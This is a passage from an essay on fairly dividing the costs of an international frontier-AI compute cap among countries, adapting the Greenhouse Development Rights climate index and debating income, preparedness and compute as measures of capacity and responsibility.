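The evidence so far is more modest. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) expects AI to raise productivity much less in developing economies than in advanced ones if present patterns of use continue. One reason is that fewer of their jobs suit AI, which helps more with office work than with manual work. Other findings in the report are more encouraging:

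- Employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI.
- ChatGPT has displaced far fewer jobs there than in high-income countries.
- Exports and start-up activity connected to AI are growing in low- and middle-income countries.
- AI tutoring has produced meaningful gains in learning in a number of countries.

The report also shows that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care examine its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

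AI seems useful for development, but not yet necessary in the way energy is. Every rich country has used energy to develop, while the case for AI rests mainly on forecasts. People also need energy and an internet connection before they can benefit from AI. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a figure of 27 percent for the share of people in low-income countries who have internet access. UNDP estimates that close to 5 percent of people use AI in many of those countries, compared with two in three in some rich ones.

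The fear of divergence is also a weaker argument against limits than it seems. If AI helps rich countries more than poor ones, slowing it everywhere could narrow the gap between them, even as poor people lost some benefits. Baer and colleagues were concerned with whether people reach a decent level of well-being, which a narrower gap does not guarantee. By that standard, the case for a limit depends on which uses of AI it would remove.

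### Using models without training them

Most limits would apply to frontier training, which the World Bank argues most developing countries don't need to do. It advises them to adopt AI first, then adapt it, and only later try to advance it. "They do not need large models or big data centers to reap its benefits," the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026). Governments in lower-income countries mostly use predictive AI, for tasks such as early warning systems, and these uses are far from the frontier.

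The World Bank says countries must adapt AI to local languages and institutions, which means buying finished tools is not enough either. But adapting a model costs far less than building one, so a cap that stopped the largest training runs could have little effect on this work.

Okolo and Raji give the main reason to doubt that using AI is enough. Companies in rich countries train most prominent models on data that represents other places poorly, and the models become standards that everyone else, including countries that only use AI, has to accept. Those companies also attract the talent and investment, which makes their lead harder to close.

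This is a serious objection to dependence, but a cap would not be the main cause of that dependence. Okolo and Raji themselves cite an estimate that training a prominent model will cost $1 billion by 2027, which most poorer states could not pay with or without a treaty. A cap would take more from India, which Cai and Guan place with Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia among the states that seek technological autonomy. India could reasonably object to losing that prospect, but the right to development in the GDR framework would not support the objection, since it protects individual well-being, not a country's technological standing.

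Users in poorer states are more exposed to changes in the supply of models. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open (others can download and modify them) has fallen steadily since 2020. A treaty that restricted the release of open models would therefore hurt these countries more than a ban on training runs they would not have attempted anyway.

Even if development did require frontier training, a climate-style exemption would not work under a cap on the size of training runs. Emissions add up, so rich countries can make room for a poor country's emissions by cutting their own further. A training cap is meant to prevent anyone from building a dangerous model, and a smaller run in California does not make a larger one in Lagos any safer. Rich countries could make room in this way only under a limit on total compute, and only if the danger came from the total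 rather than from individual models. Under a training cap, poor countries' right to develop would have to mean access to permitted AI.

### A floor of access

The UN has already discussed something similar. In 2024, its advisory body on AI proposed a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) describes the aim as a "minimum irreducible capacity" in computing, data, skills and the ability to reuse existing models. It sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no means of using AI to those that develop frontier systems. The minimum would lift a country from the lowest tier to the next, where universities or government bodies have basic computing and the first applications are being tested in health, education and farming.

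The development threshold exempts poor people from sharing the burden, but Baer and colleagues did not intend the index to raise anyone's income to $9,000. A floor would go further by obliging somebody to supply something, so its level would matter to those who supply it as well as those who receive it.

One way to set the level is to copy the reasoning behind the poverty line, which starts from the income at which people typically reach basic development goals. For AI, that would mean finding the amount of access at which schooling or health measurably improves. Researchers cannot do this yet, as the gap in the health literature shows.

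A more practical method is to list the services that people should have and work out the computing they require. Suppose each of a billion people may put ten questions a day to a model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). Each exchange runs to 2,000 tokens, or word fragments. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the daily requirement is

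10^9 people × 10 questions × 2,000 tokens × 2 × (3 × 10^10) parameters = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves a tenth of that in practice, the service needs about 140,000 chips, and perhaps two or three times as many to handle busy hours. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so the basic service would take roughly 2 percent of it, including the allowance for busy hours. The assumptions are rough, and a tenfold error would raise the share to about a fifth, but the same report finds that world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Electricity, phones and connections would probably cost more than the chips.

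The floor also has to fit under the cap on training compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of data, so a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the 10^24 limit in the strictest draft treaties. Developers often train models of this size on far more data, which would exceed the limit. If basic services turned out to need models trained on that much data, the treaty would have to let people keep using existing ones or raise its cap.

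Negotiators would also have to decide whether the floor stays fixed or rises as frontier AI improves. A fixed floor is closer to the original threshold, which marks a level of well-being rather than a position relative to the rich, but it would quickly become outdated if employers and public services came to expect better systems. A floor set at some fraction of average use in rich countries would keep pace, but it would commit the payers to open-ended costs. Regular reviews of the list of services would be a reasonable compromise, provided the recipients had a say in them. UNCTAD counts 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that belong to none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance.

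Questions to a chatbot would be only part of the floor. Cai and Guan define real inclusion as "capability provision", which covers a state's ability to evaluate models, regulate what it buys, build its own datasets and obtain computing power. A shared facility could provide some of this, and UNCTAD suggests one modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

Local control matters because a supplier can withdraw access. In June 2026, users abroad lost access to Anthropic's best models when the company suspended them on the US government's orders. A guarantee would be stronger if states could run open models on their own machines, but MIRI's draft would move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Poorer regions would therefore need such facilities, under rules that stop any one government from switching them off.

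Countries could fund the floor through the burden that the index divides among them, with the income exemption still in place. The United Nations report considers only voluntary financing and acknowledges that returns in the two lowest tiers are often too low to attract enough private investment. Under an AI version of the index, contributions would be mandatory, and the countries with the most income above the threshold would pay most of them.

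## Is income the right measure of capacity for AI?

If an AI version of the index counts frontier compute in full, income affects a country's share only through capacity. In the climate framework capacity means ability to pay, because the burden there is a bill. AI limits would impose other burdens as well, so capacity could mean any of three things:

- Ability to pay is how much money a country can give up without making poor people poorer. It suits the cost of inspectors, monitored data centres and safety research.
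- Ability to reduce AI risk depends on safety expertise, control of chips and the power to inspect them. It suits the practical work of enforcing a limit, which some countries are much better placed to do than others.
- Ability to bear the loss of AI's gains is how well people would manage without the systems that a limit prevents. It suits a burden of forgone compute.

Baer and colleagues chose income to measure ability to pay. Income is also a fair guide to how well people can bear losses, but a poor guide to what a country can do about AI risk.

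### The case for income

Baer and colleagues admit that income is a crude measure of development, since it leaves out health, security and political freedom. They kept it for three reasons. In low- and middle-income countries, it is closely linked to infant mortality, life expectancy, nutrition and schooling. It reflects what a country can pay once people have met their basic needs. It also indicates how much people consume, and therefore roughly how much they emit. This last reason fails for AI, because household spending does not indicate who trained a model, but the other two do not depend on carbon emissions.

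Statistical offices also measure national income almost everywhere, under agreed rules, whereas estimates of compute vary widely. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) puts China's share of frontier AI compute at 15 percent, while *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates about 10 percent from customs records and domestic chip production. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If a country's burden depended on its stock of chips, its government would have one more reason to hide them. Income figures have errors too, as the revision that cut China's share in the climate index showed, but income is much harder to conceal.

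Income also gives some indication of who could most easily do without AI's benefits. Cerutti, Pascual and colleagues used an International Monetary Fund (IMF) model of the world economy to estimate these benefits in *The global impact of AI*. In their optimistic case, where AI spreads without restrictions and raises productivity quickly, output after ten years is 5.4 percent higher in the United States, 3.0 to 3.5 percent higher in emerging markets and 2.7 percent higher in low-income countries. One reason for the gap is that about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 26 percent in low-income countries.

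Americans would therefore lose the most if all these gains disappeared, even as a proportion of income. For an American on the average income of 2005, a 5.4 percent loss is about $2,240 a year. For someone on $2,000 a year in a low-income country, a 2.7 percent loss is $54. But the American would give up luxuries, while the $54 might have paid for food or school fees. By the reasoning behind the development threshold, the American is better able to bear the larger loss.

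A cap on frontier training would take away only part of these gains. Another of the model's scenarios is closer to what poorer states fear from a treaty. In it, low-income countries and emerging markets other than China face continued barriers to advanced AI, and their output ends up about 1 percentage point lower than it would otherwise be.

Income doesn't reflect how heavily a country has invested in AI. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts spending on compute clusters by the biggest American technology companies at $670 billion this year, or about 2 percent of American GDP. A strict cap would make some of those clusters much less valuable, so the United States could argue that it is less able to bear a limit than its income suggests. But relief for past investment would reward the companies that had built fastest, much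 as free permits reward existing heavy users when those users are given more of them.

### AI preparedness and other alternatives

Critics of income could reply that money is beside the point if nobody in a country knows how to evaluate a model. The best-known attempt to measure what countries can do with AI is the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which covers 174 economies and uses data up to 2023. According to the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, the score is the simple average of four parts:

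- Digital infrastructure covers the spread and cost of internet and phone connections, along with secure servers, mobile payments, government services online and even the reliability of the post.
- Human capital and labour market policies covers schooling, digital skills, science and engineering graduates, wage flexibility and social protection.
- Innovation and economic integration covers research spending, publications and patents in frontier technologies, credit, trade barriers and the movement of capital and people.
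- Regulation and ethics covers how well the law adapts to digital business, how effective the government is and how far citizens can hold it to account.

The IMF rescales each indicator *x* to run from 0 to 1, using (*x* − *x*min)/(*x*max − *x*min), where *x*min and *x*max are the worst and best values of any country. It then averages the results. The country scores below come from IndiaAI, an Indian government website, and the group averages come from *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready for Artificial Intelligence* (Vota, 2026).

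| | Score |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 |
| Advanced economies, average | 0.68 |
| China | 0.63 |
| India | 0.49 |
| Emerging markets, average | 0.46 |
| Bangladesh | 0.38 |
| Low-income countries, average | 0.32 |

The ranking looks sensible, but the scores would not work as measures of capacity. A score of zero would mean that a country came last on every indicator, not that it had no capacity, so the ratio between two scores has little meaning. The American score is only 1.6 times India's, whereas in the 2005 data, average income was about 12 times as high in the United States as in India, and capacity per person was nearly 300 times as high.

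The scores also ignore a country's size. Singapore, at 0.80, scores higher than the United States. Multiplying the scores by population would correct for size, but India would then bear about 2.3 times the burden of the United States on the 2005 population figures, which is absurd. Multiplying them by national income would give a more sensible result, but mainly because income would largely determine each country's share.

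The IMF's index also doesn't measure the ability to reduce AI risk. The IMF designed it to assess readiness to adopt AI, not leadership in inventing it, and none of its indicators counts AI chips, safety researchers or inspectors. The IMF also advises against using it to rank countries, partly because several indicators rest on people's perceptions. Vota argues that national scores hide the gaps between urban and rural areas and between rich and poor. That is a serious defect for this purpose, because Baer and colleagues built the Greenhouse Development Rights index to account for inequality within countries.

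Charging countries for being prepared would also discourage them from preparing. The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice* identifies 24 countries, including China, India and Rwanda, that score higher on readiness than the complexity of their economies would predict. Better regulation explains more of the difference than any other factor. Rwanda, the only low-income country in the group, has set up an office for responsible AI and passed privacy laws that meet international standards. Under a preparedness-based index, that work would raise its bill. A government might well close a small office to reduce its contribution to AI inspections. A rise in income raises a country's bill too, but no government would keep its people poor to avoid that.

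The preparedness scores would be more useful for deciding what help countries need. The IMF's *Unlocking the Potential* (2026) recommends country-level diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, where the gaps include unreliable electricity, scarce technical skills and weak regulators. A fund that paid for a minimum level of AI access could use such a diagnosis to choose between power lines and staff training.

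Counting skilled staff has similar problems. According to Middle East AI News' *UAE, Saudi Arabia leadership highlighted in Stanford AI Index*, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia both rank in the world's top 12 for how common AI skills are. But this ranking covers AI skills in general, so it gives little idea of how many people could test a dangerous model. Skilled people can also emigrate, which would change a country's capacity without changing what its government could afford.

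### Who can act and who should pay

A country's ability to reduce risk is often specific to its circumstances and unrelated to its wealth. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Malaysian customs officers may therefore be able to do more to enforce a chip limit than officials in a much richer country through which no chips pass. The United States can also restrict chips in other countries. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand face tighter American restrictions as Washington tries to close a loophole used by Chinese firms.

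It would be hard to turn such powers into a single number. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and distinguishes where companies have their headquarters from where the work happens. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position linked to its companies and four on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Neither kind of link alone shows that the government is in control.

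An agreement doesn't need such a number if it separates doing the work from paying for it. The climate framework already does this, since wealthy countries pay for cuts in other countries that they cannot make at home. Under an AI agreement, Malaysia could likewise inspect chip shipments while all countries share the cost according to income. A richer country with no chips passing through it would contribute money instead of customs officers. This would also avoid charging countries more for being useful to enforcement.

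### Counting compute twice

Compute stock has more appeal than preparedness as a measure of capacity, because compute is what a cap limits. A country with many chips can more easily give some up, and its companies are likely to employ people who understand the systems. But if responsibility also depends on past compute, the index would count nearly the same thing twice.

Chips stay in use for several years, so today's stock consists mostly of the recent purchases that made recent training runs possible. One figure could therefore almost serve for both capacity and responsibility. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States. MUFG puts the European Union's share of frontier compute below 5 percent. The table combines these figures with the 2005 capacity shares in an equally weighted sum, with the European figure rounded up to 5 percent.

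| Share (%) | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute | 72 | 5 |
| Capacity based on income, 2005 | 31.8 | 29.0 |
| Burden if both terms use compute | 72 | 5 |
| Burden if capacity uses income | 52 | 17 |

This is an illustration rather than an estimate of current shares, because the income data are old and the 2005 figures for the European Union include the United Kingdom. Still, the European share falls by more than two-thirds when compute replaces income. The weight negotiators give to capacity also stops affecting the result. A country with 5 percent of the compute owes 5 percent of the burden at any weight, so the index simply divides the burden in proportion to compute.

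Defending that rule as a version of "the polluter pays" would make a separate term for capacity pointless, because the term is meant to bring in countries that can help with a problem even if they did little to cause it. Rich countries with few chips benefit from a safer world as much as anyone and could easily afford to contribute.

A similar complaint applies to the climate index, because a rich country's income raises both its capacity and its responsibility. But that overlap leaves every rich country with a substantial share of the burden, whereas counting compute twice would leave most of them with little or none. An AI version that counts compute in full would also remove the climate index's overlap, since income would no longer be used to calculate responsibility.

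The one real advantage of measuring compute stock is that it would quickly pick up newcomers that are building now but have little history. But it would also increase the obligations of governments that had bought machines to widen access. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) describes India's plan to deploy more than 38,000 graphics processors as public infrastructure, like water or electricity. Poorer states don't need a compute-based measure to protect them, since most African countries would owe very little whether capacity meant chips or income. At the event it covers, Shikoh Gitau, who runs an AI company focused on Africa, said the continent could get only about 5 percent of the 2.5 million processor-hours it needs each year.

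### The rich minority in poorer countries

Using income revives a dispute that Baer and colleagues started deliberately. Developing countries had argued successfully that climate treaties should exempt them because their average incomes were low. Baer and colleagues replied that averages hide a "North within the South", a growing group of people who live much as rich Westerners do. Their example was Mukesh Ambani, then the 14th richest man in the world, who was building a 60-storey home in Mumbai at an estimated cost of half a billion dollars. They also quoted a *Financial Times* article that described one India in the first world and another in the third.

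The index's creators thought it absurd to count the small incomes of peasants towards India's capacity while ignoring Ambani's billions. They also thought that no agreement would survive politically if it charged middle-class people in rich countries and exempted tycoons in poor ones. Baer (2012) wrote in *The greenhouse development rights framework for global burden sharing* that every country owes something because every country has some wealthy people.

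The main objection is that India, not Ambani, signs treaties and receives the bill, and the Indian government might collect the money from anyone. Baer (2009) conceded in *Greenhouse Development Rights* that a right to development held by individuals has no obvious legal meaning in a treaty among sovereign states. Baer and colleagues described the approach as consistent with economic justice between classes rather than nations, but it does not change the sovereignty of states. In practice, the index estimates what a government could raise if it taxed its rich citizens effectively, which many governments can't do.

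The Ambani example also exposes a weakness in the log-normal curve that the index uses to estimate incomes. Fitted to India's 2005 figures, the curve puts only a few dozen people above $100,000 a year and nobody above $1 million. The index counts millions of moderately prosperous Indians but misses Ambani. A luxury threshold would not help, because the curve puts almost nobody in India above it. Governments would need to add the highest incomes separately, using tax records or estimates of large fortunes.

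These fortunes are now going into AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists three announced Indian data-centre projects, of 3, 1 and 1 gigawatts, and Ambani's company, Reliance Industries, is among the investors in the country's data centres. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) puts the cost of a gigawatt at $10 billion to $20 billion or more, so completing the three projects would cost $50 billion to $100 billion or more. People who can finance such projects can help pay for AI safety, even though most of their compatriots cannot.

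A data centre is a less straightforward example than a private palace, because it may serve Indian schools and hospitals as well as its owners. Counting its chips as capacity would penalise those users along with the owners, while counting the owners' income would not penalise the users. India could also collect from these owners more easily than from most rich people, because a data centre is hard to move or hide. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, rate a tax on floating-point operations as highly auditable but with a high risk of discouraging innovation. The objection that states cannot reach their elites is therefore weaker for AI than for luxury emissions, if a government competing for data centres is willing to tax them.

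### The Gulf states

The Gulf states show why a list of developing countries is a bad way to measure capacity. The Kyoto Protocol gave them no binding targets, although several were already among the richest countries per person. Under the index, much of their population's income would fall above the threshold, and no one would have to decide whether they count as developed.

The Gulf states' compute is growing quickly from a low base. Alexander cites an industry count of about 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity installed or under construction across the region at the end of 2024. Most of it was for ordinary cloud services. Abu Dhabi has since announced a 5-gigawatt campus, whose first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February, Iran attacked American-operated data centres in the region. Alexander still expects the Gulf to remain prominent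 in AI.

A measure of past compute would assign the Gulf states little responsibility, and a measure of current compute would swing as data centres were built or hit by missiles. It is also unclear whose capacity that compute would represent. The Middle East Institute thinks the Gulf could become the world's third major centre of compute, but that its commercial and technical ties to American companies would make it an extension of American AI power. Kuwait has resources similar to its neighbours' but has lagged well behind them in AI, so a compute-based measure would charge it much less. An income-based measure would treat it like its neighbours, which seems right when everyone's safety depends on the bill being paid.

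### Profits, shares and sovereign funds

Income nonetheless misses a large part of the Gulf's ability to pay. Alexander puts the assets of the region's sovereign wealth funds, which invest state money for the long term, at more than $5 trillion. Abu Dhabi's MGX is a co-founder of Stargate, the American data-centre project. Kuwait may have few AI chips at home, but it owns part of the industry abroad through the Kuwait Investment Authority, which joined MGX in a group that bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator valued at $40 billion, in October 2025.

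The climate index calculates average income from gross domestic product (GDP), which counts what a country produces within its borders and leaves out earnings on foreign investments. If the Gulf funds earned 4 percent a year, they would bring in $200 billion, or about 8 percent of the region's GDP, and much of that would come from abroad. Switching to gross national income would add dividends and interest from other countries but still leave out gains from rising share prices, which are probably a large part of what such funds earn.

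Corporate profits cause a different problem. Household surveys miss the profits that companies retain. GDP includes them, but the index then spreads them over the population as though they were household income, and in a poor country most of that money falls below the threshold. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational AI companies can also transfer ownership of their digital assets to affiliates in low-tax jurisdictions and record profits there. This makes those jurisdictions look richer than they are and the countries where the owners live look poorer.

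Most AI wealth is held in shares, and an investor whose shares rise in value by a billion dollars has no additional income until he or she sells them. Nvidia's market value briefly exceeded $5 trillion. Epoch AI found that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An index based on income would count some of these companies' profits, but hardly any of their shareholders' unrealized gains.

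The best remedy is to assign this wealth to its owners and then apply the threshold to them as individuals. Suppose Fairland, the imaginary country of one million people who all earn $5,000, also has a public fund that earns $1 billion a year. Each citizen's share is $1,000, which raises everyone's income to $6,000. That is still below the $9,000 threshold, so Fairland owes nothing. If a single family owned the fund, nearly all of its income would count as capacity. In a Gulf state, where many citizens are already above the threshold, much of the public fund's income would also count. The same rule protects a poor country that relies on an oil fund to pay for schools, and it treats people of equal means equally, as Baer and colleagues do.

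Collecting from a sovereign fund should be easier than collecting from a wealthy individual, because the government that receives the bill already controls the money. Private shareholdings would be harder to trace, and their value depends partly on investors expecting AI to keep advancing. A strict cap could cut share prices sharply as the first payments came due. An index that included this wealth should therefore use an average over several years, or an assumed return of a few percent, instead of the latest market price.

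## What would it mean for a state to be responsible for AI risk?

An index based only on capacity would charge every country according to its income above the threshold, even though countries with similar means may have behaved very differently. Page (2011), in *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens*, compares Australia and Germany, which had similar incomes per person in 2006. Between 1900 and 2004, Germany emitted about 890 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each person living there in 2007, and Australia about 580. A rule based only on wealth would still charge each Australian slightly more than each German. Sharing AI burdens by income alone would likewise charge a rich country with no frontier developers as much as an equally rich one with several.

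A country might have a duty to pay for its past conduct because it caused harm, imposed a risk on others, used more than its share of a limited resource, or benefited from the activity that caused the problem. For carbon dioxide, all four reasons apply mainly to the same rich countries, so negotiators can often avoid choosing among the reasons, but for AI the four reasons apply to different countries.

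### Why AI risk does not accumulate like carbon dioxide

Greenhouse gases have two properties that AI risk lacks. Page calls them "stock pollutants" because the warming they cause depends on how much has built up over generations, not on emissions in any one year. They also mix evenly through the atmosphere, so the climate index can add up tonnes from different years and countries.

Equal amounts of training compute can add very different amounts of risk, whereas equal emissions of carbon dioxide in the same year have almost identical effects. Suppose three companies use the same amount of compute in 2024 to train equally capable models. Company A keeps its model on its own servers and deletes it in 2026. Company B publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and thousands of people download them. Company C keeps its model private but publishes a training method that halves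 the compute needed for the next one. In 2027, A's model adds no risk by itself. B's model is as dangerous as it was at release, or more so if users have learned to remove its safeguards. C's method lets anyone train later models with less compute.

Deleting a model does not fully undo the effects of building it, because A's engineers remember what they learned and may have used the model's output to train its successor. Scientists can estimate roughly how fast carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how fast know-how is lost.

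Another difference is that nine years of emissions make the tenth year warmer, while nine years of AI risk need not make the tenth more dangerous. If frontier AI carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent. But if the first nine years passed safely, the chance in the tenth would still be 1 percent.

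Finally, a model's danger depends on who can use it, what they can use it for, and what safeguards are in place. A large model in a sealed laboratory may threaten fewer people than a smaller one with access to a power grid's controls.

### Causing harm

Shue begins *Global environment and international inequality* with the rule, taught by parents everywhere, that children should clean up their own mess. People who leave their mess to others keep the benefit of making it and put the burden on people who never agreed to bear it. Shue concludes that the victims may demand that the offender take on extra burdens, at least large enough to cancel the unfair advantage. He adds that someone who breaks a thing and expects another person to fix it treats that person as a servant.

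Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, distinguishes two ways of making polluters pay. In the "micro-version", a polluter pays for the damage its own act caused. In the "macro-version", polluters as a group pay for all the damage, each in proportion to its pollution. Climate policy needs the macro-version, since no one can trace a flood to one factory. AI accidents may often suit the micro-version. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, investigators might well find out whose model it was, and the hospital could sue under ordinary liability law, without any need for an index.

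Caney's main objection to the polluter-pays principle is also weaker for AI. Many of the people who caused climate change are dead, and he thinks it unfair to charge their descendants. Nearly everyone who has trained a frontier model is alive, and most of the companies still exist.

The harm that compute caps are meant to prevent has not happened, so no country's share of it can be calculated. If the catastrophe did occur, charging countries for it would come too late to prevent it and perhaps too late for anyone to collect the money. Page says that holding someone responsible for an outcome requires an identifiable harmful event, identifiable victims and a way to trace the harm to whoever caused it. He thinks it is hard to show that even climate change meets these conditions. Most of the risk from frontier AI meets none of them yet, so charging countries for its prevention needs a different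 justification.

### Using up a shared budget

Neumayer (2000), in *In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, treats the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions as something that belongs equally to everyone, wherever and whenever they live. Countries that have used more than their share owe the difference. He defines a country's historical emission debt as

debt = Σ [*E*ᵢ(*j*) − (*P*ᵢ(*j*)/*P*(*j*)) · *E*(*j*)]

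Here *E*ᵢ(*j*) is the part of country *i*'s emissions from year *j* that is still in the atmosphere at the end of the period, and *E*(*j*) is the same figure for the world. *P*ᵢ(*j*) and *P*(*j*) are the populations of the country and the world in that year. The sum runs over every year counted. The debts of all countries add up to zero, so if some countries are debtors, others must be creditors.

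We can roughly calculate each country's debt from the 2007 data of Baer and colleagues if we ignore decay and changes in population. The United States had 4.7 percent of the world's people and produced 23.7 percent of emissions from 1990 to 2005, so its debt was 19 percent of world emissions. China had a credit of 6.6 percent and India 13.2 percent, but both owe something under the GDR index.

Caney objects that this argument from equality works only if equality should hold between countries rather than between people. He imagines two families, one of which sent a boy to Eton several generations ago. He says it would be bizarre to give that family's child a worse education today to even things out. This objection is also much weaker for AI, because the people who used more than their share would mostly be the ones who bore the burden.

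A more basic problem for AI is that past training uses up no common stock. If a treaty allows 60 units of frontier compute next year, training runs from the past decade do not reduce that amount. Equal shares also make little sense when what is shared is dangerous. Page reports Oxfam's estimate that everyone could emit 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year indefinitely without warming reaching 2°C. There is no similar harmless ration of a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

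The formula fits compute badly. The United States, with about 4 percent of the world's population and most of its AI supercomputer performance, would have a huge debt. But China has 15 percent of that performance and 17 percent of the population, so the country with the second-largest AI industry would be a small creditor, entitled to compensation for frontier models it had not trained.

Time is the nearest thing to a shared budget in AI. Governments and researchers need time to prepare for more dangerous systems, and a company that brings those systems forward by a year leaves everyone a year less to prepare. This seems to me the best case for the comparison, but nobody can divide that year into equal shares per person. It is easier to say that the company has increased everyone's risk.

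### Benefiting from AI

Page (2012), in *Give it up for climate change*, argues that the states that gain most from the activities causing climate change should pay most to prevent it. He prefers a version of this principle based on unjust enrichment. His 2011 article compares rich countries to people who live on the interest from stolen property, who may not have stolen it themselves but should not keep the proceeds while the victims go without.

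Caney points out that this principle abandons "the polluter pays", since it charges people who polluted nothing. He also applies Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Without industrialisation, different couples would have met and had different children, so no one alive today can be better off because of industrialisation, as they would not exist without it. Page replies that the existence of states, unlike that of individuals, does not depend on who met and when they had children. The dispute hardly matters for AI, because almost everyone who profits from today's models was born before companies trained them.

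A charge for unjust enrichment requires an injustice. A Danish accountant who drafts letters with a chatbot has gained from AI, but there is no obvious victim. There would be a victim only if the developer put other people at undue risk by building the model, so the argument from benefit depends on an argument about risk. The charge would also apply to farmers and pupils in poor countries who use the same chatbot. Page accepts that the duty is weak when the beneficiaries are poor, and would limit it to what a state can afford after meeting its people's basic needs.

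Wealth that came from an activity is also hard to separate from wealth that would have existed anyway. Page uses the value of produced assets per person as a proxy, which in 1994 was $62,000 in North America, $55,000 in Western Europe and $4,000 in South Asia. These figures measure general wealth, which an AI index would already count as capacity. They are also similar for North America and Western Europe, which have very different records in frontier AI.

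*Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015) rejects the beneficiary-pays principle, both for climate change and in general. Designers of an AI index need not reject it entirely. Benefit helps explain why rich countries should pay more, beyond their ability to do so, though this explanation is weaker for AI because most of their wealth predates the technology. It does not justify adding a separate term for benefit to the formula.

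### Imposing risk

People often think that endangering others is wrong even when no one is harmed. But nearly every useful activity endangers someone, so a theory has to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. In his 2003 article *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly meets this standard, since drivers endanger one another but almost everyone needs the roads.

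It is not clear that the risk from frontier AI can be justified to everyone exposed to it. AI developers may endanger people in Malawi as much as people in California, but few Malawians use AI and none had a say in the decision to build it. Wider access and a real voice in the rules would make the same level of risk easier to justify to them. So would having the developers' countries help pay to keep the risk down.

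Such a contribution can be required before any accident happens. American nuclear plants, including those that have never harmed anyone, pay fees that cover most of their regulator's costs. Van Asselt's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* reports that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in an opinion of May 2025. The court found that some companies bear greater responsibility for climate change because of the risk their activities create, and that states must supervise them more strictly.

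Page's view that a raised risk is not enough doesn't clearly count against this ground, because he is discussing who caused an adverse outcome, whereas the costs of an AI limit are costs of prevention. Prevention becomes necessary as soon as someone creates the danger, whether or not harm follows. Page himself includes payments for exposure to continuing or future risk among the burdens of climate change.

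A danger that has passed is a harder case. Someone who drives home drunk and hits nobody has wronged the other people on the road, but there is no damage to repair. On Shue's principle, he might still owe the advantage he took, such as the price of the taxi he didn't call. Similarly, a company that skipped safety tests to release a model early would owe the value of its head start. That debt is real in principle, but I doubt anyone could price it, and any profits from the head start already raise the country's income and therefore its capacity. An index would do better to count only continuing risks, including those from weights and methods released years ago.

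Competition makes it harder to assign responsibility for risk. Suppose company A's work carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and its success prompts company B to start a project that adds another percentage point. A seems responsible for both points, since neither would exist without it, and B seems responsible for the point its project added. Those shares add up to three points, but the total risk is only two. Splitting B's point equally between them would give A 1.5 points and B 0.5, which add up to the correct total.

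That solution would let B raise A's bill by building something more dangerous. It seems better to charge each company for its own project and to treat the race as a reason for limits that bind everyone. A company should still pay even if a rival would have built the same model anyway. Under Caney's macro-version, the group pays for the whole problem, and each member's share depends on what it did.

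Some work with frontier models makes the world safer, for example by finding security flaws before criminals do, and it may seem fair to give developers credit for it. Climate negotiators faced a similar question about forests. *The global community and distributions of rights and responsibilities* (Arler, 2020) describes how Canada and the United States wanted countries to subtract the carbon absorbed by their forests from their emissions. Arler objects that this could reward countries for past deforestation, because they now have the most room to replant. Likewise, a company that repairs a flaw in its own model has only reduced a risk it created. It should bear less of the burden because the risk is lower, but it should receive extra credit only for protecting against other people's systems.

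### From a company's acts to a state's bill

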